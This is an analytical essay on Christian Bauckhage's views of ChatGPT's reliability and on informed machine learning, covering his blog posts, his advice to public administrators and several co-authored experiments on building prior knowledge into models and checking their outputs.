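Bauckhage concludes that ChatGPT can converse well enough to pass the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its written conversation from a human's. But he says this doesn't mean it knows how the world works, and its failures support that point. One clear failure is enough to show that a system can talk sensibly about bags without understanding them, just as one bad program is enough to show that expert-looking code can be worthless.

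Such chats can't show how often the failures happen. Bauckhage chose the questions as he went along, changed the wording between attempts and stopped when he no longer expected better answers. Successes are even weaker evidence. If a chatbot gives a false answer one time in twenty, a user still has about a 60 percent chance of asking ten questions without meeting an error, and may well conclude that it is reliable. To estimate the rate, someone would have to set the questions and the scoring in advance and ask each question many times. The results would also apply only to the version tested, and OpenAI has replaced the one he tried.

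The same limits apply to his third *ChatGPT* post, from 10 February 2023, in which he tried to find out whether ChatGPT is conscious. He asked about its sense of self, then its feelings, then, in more technical language, its internal state, and it denied being a person every time. He suspected that OpenAI had arranged these denials to avoid another controversy like the one in 2022, when a Google employee claimed that the company's LaMDA model had become conscious. He conceded that the conversation isn't evidence either way, since a conscious chatbot could also deny being conscious, and that as a computer scientist he isn't really qualified to say what consciousness is.

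He nevertheless ends the post convinced that ChatGPT is not conscious. His reason is that people are so good at recognising other people that they see faces in burnt toast, and a machine that has learned from vast amounts of human writing will naturally sound human. This is a good reason to disregard the impression of a mind, but it doesn't show that there is no mind. That would take a theory of what consciousness requires, which he leaves to cognitive scientists, psychologists and philosophers. The question of trust doesn't require such a theory, because people can trust a chatbot that sounds like a well-informed person as they would trust such a person, whether or not it is conscious.

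### From warning to use

Bauckhage never took the errors as a reason to dismiss the technology. He opened the fifth post by objecting to press reports that called modern AI a fluke because it gave wrong answers. He wrote that it was valid to point out the shortcomings but shortsighted to play down the disruptive potential. He was right, because a system can change how people work long before they can rely on it.

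Bauckhage gives this side of his view more prominence in the administration slides. He argues there that language models are disruptive because of their emergent problem-solving abilities, which appear in large models although nobody trained for them specifically. He says officials should get used to AI as a tool for office work such as summarising and anonymising texts, filling in forms, and extracting figures from financial reports. In one example, a model is given a passage about the effect of higher interest rates on a company's investments and correctly assigns a decline of $4.9 billion to 2018 and one of $2.8 billion to 2019.

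Another example concerns contradictions, a weakness of the technology that Bauckhage criticised in January 2023, when he also predicted that the next generation would handle them much better. A report states that a company raised capital in 2020 by issuing 5,000 new shares, but also that its total equity did not increase that year. The model flags this as a contradiction. The statements could both be true, however, if a loss of the same size cancelled out the new capital. The flag is therefore a good reason to check the report again, but it doesn't prove that the report contains an error.

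The optimism about these office tasks is easier to accept because, unlike in the quantum computing chat, the user has the relevant text and can compare the answer with it. Somebody who asks a chatbot a question without supplying a text has to find another source or trust the model's statistics.

He also tells the officials that the leading models are proprietary and "anything but open", and he recommends open ones for data security, naming Teuken 7B as a German example. An authority can run an open model on its own computers, so citizens' files never reach an outside company. In *ChatGPT und Co*, a Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft podcast episode from February 2023, he had already discussed what Germany would need to run good language models itself, including the European consortium OpenGPT-X and a dedicated AI data centre. Running an open model locally protects confidentiality, but it doesn't make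 the model less likely to invent facts.

The weakest part of the slides is the forecast. Bauckhage shows a 2016 chart in which the number of connections in artificial neural networks rises past that of the bee, mouse and cat brains towards that of the human brain, and he predicts that people will see incredible things. But size alone evidently doesn't determine ability. His own table puts DeepSeek V3, from 2025, at a little over a third of the estimated size of GPT-4, from 2023, and at about a seventh of the training computation, yet he counts both among the models that are much better than the original ChatGPT. The chart also doesn't measure reliability.

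In a September 2025 interview with the University of Bonn, Bauckhage placed himself "definitely in the optimistic camp" and said that AI could make life easier in many ways if people used it cleverly. The university's AI Think Tank, which had more than 20 members, recommended enabling AI in research and teaching instead of banning it, with first trials in secure "sandbox" systems that pass no data to third parties. It also saw a use for AI in filling in and checking forms, because many administrative staff will soon retire.

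Bauckhage repeated his 2023 warning that AI can hallucinate, and said universities must therefore teach students to check their results as well as to write and program. He said universities also need new kinds of exam. When ChatGPT came out, he tried some very difficult maths exercises on it, and it solved them so well that he no longer considers online written exams like those of the pandemic workable.

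Bauckhage reassured readers that they don't need to become AI experts, and compared AI with smartphones, which people now use without thinking. But elsewhere in the interview he warns against using AI that way. A false statement is also harder to notice than a smartphone failure, which is usually visible. The comparison works better if he means only that users needn't know how the models work. He recognised the bad program because he knew qiskit, not because he understood neural networks. Students will therefore still have to learn to program and to write so that they can check what AI produces.

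Checking also takes time, which he doesn't discuss. If a clerk needs ten minutes to fill in a form and four to check one filled in by an AI system, the system saves time. If a proper check means going back through the whole file, the system may save no time, and the clerk will be tempted to skip the check. The temptation grows as errors become rarer. Even someone who can check a page of code can't check everything a team of AI agents writes overnight, so users will need automatic tests or somebody else's assurance for work on that scale.

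An independent audit could provide such assurance, but Bauckhage doesn't say whether he favours one. He doesn't discuss certification, legal regulation or catastrophic risks from AI in these posts, the slides or the interview, and he has made no well-known statement about them in the German press. This isn't evidence of his view either way.

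## Does building knowledge into machine learning make it more trustworthy?

Bauckhage proposes hybrid machine learning as a remedy for chatbots' false answers. He and colleagues at IAIS have worked on what they call informed machine learning since at least 2019, before ChatGPT was released. They have tested it on traffic signs, street scenes and artificial data. Built-in knowledge helped most when training data were scarce or conditions changed. It makes some models more reliable, but reliability is only one part of trustworthiness. Using knowledge to check a model's answers does more for trust than using it only in training.

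### What counts as informed machine learning

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey by fourteen authors including von Rueden, Mayer and Bauckhage, defines informed machine learning as learning from both data and prior knowledge. The knowledge must come from an independent source, have a formal representation such as an equation or a logic rule, and enter the learning process explicitly. Ordinary machine learning also uses knowledge, for instance when people label training examples, but that knowledge is hard to inspect separately from the rest of the work. Bauckhage also supervised the doctoral thesis of the survey's lead author, von Rüden's *Informed Machine Learning* (2023).

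The survey asks three questions about each method:

- Where does the knowledge come from? It can come from science, from everyday knowledge of the world, or from the experience of experts.
- What form does it take? The survey lists eight: algebraic equations, differential equations, simulation results, spatial invariances (a rotated triangle is still a triangle), logic rules, knowledge graphs, probabilistic relations and human feedback.
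- Where does it enter the learning pipeline? Developers can add simulated examples to the training data, restrict the kinds of model that training can produce, change the learning algorithm, or compare the finished model's predictions with what they already know.

In one of the survey's examples, a model predicts the temperature of lakes. Deeper water is at least as dense as the water above it, so a developer can penalise the model when its predictions imply otherwise. This knowledge comes from physics, is expressed as an inequality, and enters through the learning algorithm.

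The definition is broad. von Rueden and colleagues count the standard network design for image recognition as a use of knowledge, because it assumes an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. They also count human preferences between a system's behaviours. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on such preferences, so the chatbot Bauckhage criticised was arguably already an informed system. The useful question is therefore which knowledge helps and at which point.

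### How a rule enters the training

Training normally looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on the examples. The survey adds a term for knowledge, so that the learning algorithm looks for the model f that minimises this sum:

λₗ Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λᵣ R(f) + λₖ Lₖ(f(xᵢ), xᵢ)

L measures the gap between the model's prediction for an input xᵢ and the label yᵢ. R penalises needlessly complicated models. Lₖ measures how badly the predictions break a known rule, and the three λs weight the terms. Lₖ does not use the label yᵢ, so developers can also apply the rule to unlabelled examples.

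In an invented example, a faulty sensor reads the mass of an object as −1 kg. The learning algorithm uses squared error and adds a penalty of five times the amount by which a prediction falls below zero.

| Predicted mass | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 kg | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| −1 kg | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 kg | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 kg | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

A prediction of −2 kg fits the data better than one of 0.5 kg, although nothing can weigh −2 kg. With the penalty added, 0.5 kg scores better.

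But the rule only penalizes impossible answers. If the object really weighs 3 kg, the correct prediction has a squared error of 16 and so a higher total than a prediction of −2 kg. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule. With a weight of one instead of five, the best prediction would be −0.5 kg, because breaking the rule slightly would add less to the total than moving further from the faulty reading. Von Rueden and colleagues name the choice of weights as a challenge. A developer who needs certainty can instead design the model so that it cannot output a negative number, or reject negative outputs afterwards.

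### What the experiments found

Bauckhage co-authored three tests of such methods between 2021 and 2023. The tests used small networks, some with designs that were already old, so the results are weak evidence of how today's large models would behave.

In *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge* (2022), von Rueden, Houben and colleagues trained a network first on idealised pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, then on photographs of real signs. They made 100 shifted, resized or slightly rotated variants of each idealised picture. They compared this method with using ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, in the first stage, and with skipping that stage entirely. Each figure is the average percentage of signs the network recognised correctly over ten runs.

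| Photographs of signs used in training | No preparation | Sign pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet, then sign pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 16.6 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 41.7 |
| 592 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 85.5 |
| 4,710 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| 37,890 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 97.3 |

(Accuracy dips in the third row because the two larger sets contain series of 30 photographs from the same scene, so 4,710 photographs show fewer different scenes than 592 separate ones.)

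The sign pictures raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points when photographs were scarce, but by less than one point on the full set, which is within the normal variation between runs. A manufacturer with plenty of photographs would therefore gain little accuracy on ordinary test images.

A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to trust because it tested the networks under changed conditions. The team trained networks on one collection of handwritten digits and tested them on another with different handwriting. Preparing the networks on idealised digits raised accuracy from 41.7 to 56.0 percent with 50 training images and from 71.9 to 76.4 percent with 50,000, so here the benefit persisted with plentiful data. Even the best network still misread almost one digit in four. Most of the benefit depended on distorted variants of the idealised digits, since a single idealised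 picture of each digit raised accuracy only to 42.1 and 72.7 percent. Distorted variants of real digits also helped, but less, raising accuracy to 47.7 and 73.6 percent.

In *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?* (2023), von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage studied why knowledge helps in some cases and not in others, using artificial data that they could control completely. They generated 288 points in three clusters and trained a small network to identify which cluster a point belonged to. Additional clusters represented prior knowledge and a changed environment. They moved these additional clusters away from the training data in steps of 0.25, up to a distance of 3.5, and repeated the training ten times for each arrangement, with six amounts of data from 10 to 300 points.

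On ordinary test data, knowledge helped more the closer it was to the training data. In the changed environment, it helped most when it was far from the training data and close to the new conditions. This is plausible but hard to use in advance, because developers rarely know what the new conditions will be. A law of physics will probably still hold under them, but a rule of thumb based on current practice may not. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between, say, a traffic rule and a set of photographs.

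### Checking a car's view against a map

The earliest of the three tests used knowledge to check a finished model. In *Street-Map Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2021), von Rueden, Wirtz and colleagues at IAIS and Volkswagen studied networks that label every pixel of a camera image as road, car, pavement and so on. Their method converts the labelled image into a view from above and lays it over a street map of the same place. It then calculates how much of the predicted road is on the map and how much of the mapped road the network found, leaving out places where cars or plants might block the view.

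In one scene, the network mistook a parking space for road, and only 88 percent of the road it predicted was on the map. In another, it missed a junction on the right and found only 90 percent of the mapped road. Both scenes stood out because typical values were around 95 percent, and a comparison with human labels confirmed the errors.

The team advertises that the method needs no human labels, which are expensive. Their experiment needed them, however, because the recorded GPS positions were too inaccurate. An algorithm shifted each position until the map fitted the human-labelled image as well as possible, which raised the average overlap score from 0.50 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The team started with 3,475 scenes, removed those with areas shared by cars and pedestrians, and then kept only the half in which the map fitted best. The result shows that the check can find errors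 when the position and the map are good. It doesn't show how many errors the check would find in ordinary traffic, though more precise positioning and better maps would help.

A disagreement between the map and the camera network also doesn't show which is wrong, since roadworks may have made the map out of date. But the two tend to fail for different reasons, so a disagreement is a useful warning.

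### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Another way to check a model is to ask for an explanation, as the transparency rules of the 2019 whitepaper require in some cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), by Müller, Toborek and colleagues including Bauckhage, makes such explanations look less dependable. The Rashomon effect, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, is that many different models can fit the same data equally well.

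The team trained 100 networks on each of three tables of measurements (of beans, breast tumours and radar signals) and 20 on news texts. For each task, they used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the best. Nearly all qualified, except on the radar data, where 51 of the 100 did. The outputs of the networks they kept were almost indistinguishable.

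Five common explanation methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to a result, often picked out different features in different networks. Different methods also gave conflicting explanations of the same network. Müller and colleagues conclude that nobody should reuse an explanation of one model for another in critical settings, however similar their performance. An operator who retrains a model would therefore have to produce new explanations even if its accuracy hasn't changed. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) examines the same problem in models that interpret driving scenes.

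Prior knowledge could narrow the choice of models, because a developer can discard those that break a known rule. But a model can satisfy the rule for a bad reason. Some hybrid systems attach a logical justification to a network's answer, but van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* that the justification need not reflect how the network computed the answer. A lender's system might give low income as the reason for refusing a loan when the network had relied on the applicant's postcode.

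### Knowledge in training, as a tool and as a check

Developers can use knowledge in training, as a tool while the system runs, or as a check on its outputs, and users have to trust something different in each case.

When knowledge such as a rule is used in training, it ends up in the model's weights along with everything else the model has learned. Nobody can look up the rule there, and only tests show how well the model follows it.

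A system can also consult a tool while it works. In 2023, for example, Bauckhage recommended Wolfram's proposal to connect language models to a program that calculates. Another example is retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) treats retrieval and further training as two ways to give a language model knowledge. Retrieval lets users read the source themselves, but the model may still misread the document or not consult the tool when it should.

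A check works regardless of how the model arrived at its answer. The street map is one example, and running Bauckhage's faulty quantum program on all four pairs of inputs would have been another. In the literature that von Rueden and colleagues surveyed, researchers mostly added knowledge to improve performance, but those who applied it to finished models mainly wanted the results to agree with existing knowledge, to make AI secure and trustworthy.

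Mathematics now has the clearest example, although the comparison is not Bauckhage's. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-written proofs of long-open problems, many with versions that a proof checker had confirmed, meaning a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Mathematicians can rely on a checked proof without knowing how the model found it or how many false ones it produced first, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant.

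Few other fields have a check as complete as a proof checker, which covers everything the theorem states. The street map covers only the position of the road, so a network could match it perfectly and still fail to detect a child standing there.

### Do rules deserve more trust than data?

Rules can be wrong. The survey's example of everyday knowledge is that a bird has feathers and can fly, but penguins cannot fly. An earlier version of the survey quotes the rule that an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird, which would make butterflies birds. Building such a rule into the training would push the model towards errors it might have avoided by learning from the data alone. Rules can also be incomplete, like the one about negative mass.

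Much of what matters for trust is hard to state formally. Von Rueden and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of experts' intuition, and suggest research on turning human feedback into logical rules. A developer can enforce one of the audit catalogue's definitions of fairness during training, but no formula can determine which definition a lender ought to use. Bauckhage, Schulz and von Rüden (2025), in *Introduction and Overview*, write that prior knowledge can help to ensure conformity with regulations or safety demands. This is convincing for a maximum temperature or a speed limit, but much less so for a duty to treat applicants fairly.

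General models, which rival the programme's approach, have improved greatly since 2022, mainly through more data, more computing power and further training, with few hand-written rules. The smaller companies that Bauckhage hoped to help with hybrid systems can now adapt a general model instead. There was already a hint of this in the traffic sign experiment, where, with 592 photographs, training first on ImageNet helped as much as the sign pictures did. But adding the sign pictures to ImageNet gained another nine points, so the two approaches can complement each other. It is unclear whether they still do with today's models, since none of his co-authored tests includes one.

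The case for formal knowledge is stronger in industry, where data are often scarce and the physics is well understood. *Informed Machine Learning*, edited by Schulz and Bauckhage (2025), has chapters on cooling systems, nonwoven fabrics, the fatigue strength of materials and the properties of glass. Measurements and the laws of thermodynamics may let a model predict how a particular cooling plant behaves on a hot day, but text from the internet won't.

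Despite the success of general models, one good reason to build in explicit rules is that people can verify them. An engineer can read, dispute and correct a stated rule, whereas tests of learned behavior only estimate how reliable it is. A model that has stayed within a speed limit in 10,000 trials may break it in the next one, but a simple program between the model and the engine can block every command that exceeds the limit. An inspector can check that program with ordinary software testing. This makes the system more reliable, but only in what the rule covers. The rule must also stay outside the model or be part of its design, because a penalty during training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

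There is less evidence for Bauckhage's 2023 expectation that hybrid systems would be easier to explain and less biased. The survey found that interpretability was only a minor goal of research in the field, and in 2023 von Rueden and colleagues still called how to measure it an open question. None of the tests Bauckhage co-authored measured bias against groups of people.

### The current programme at the Lamarr Institute

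The Lamarr Institute defines itself partly by this idea. On its *Research on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* page, it calls for a third generation of AI, after rule-based expert systems and systems that learn from examples. It names this generation "Triangular AI" because it would combine data, knowledge and context. Context includes the available hardware, changes in the surroundings and interaction with people. The institute expects reliable knowledge to be the key to AI that solves general tasks in a trustworthy way. That expectation is reasonable, but the experiments so far concern narrow tasks.

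The Lamarr Institute's *Hybrid Machine Learning* describes the part of the programme for which Bauckhage is one of two contacts. One group of projects applies geometry, probability theory and other mathematics to how networks represent images and relations. Another develops models that must agree with existing theories, for example by describing changes over time with equations like those of physics. The most ambitious project trains "artificial scientists", networks that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) to construct new theories out of equations.

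That last project has an advantage over a chatbot because it produces an explicit equation. Other scientists can read the equation and compare its predictions with new measurements, without having to trust the network that proposed it. The measurements need to be new because many wrong equations can fit the old ones.
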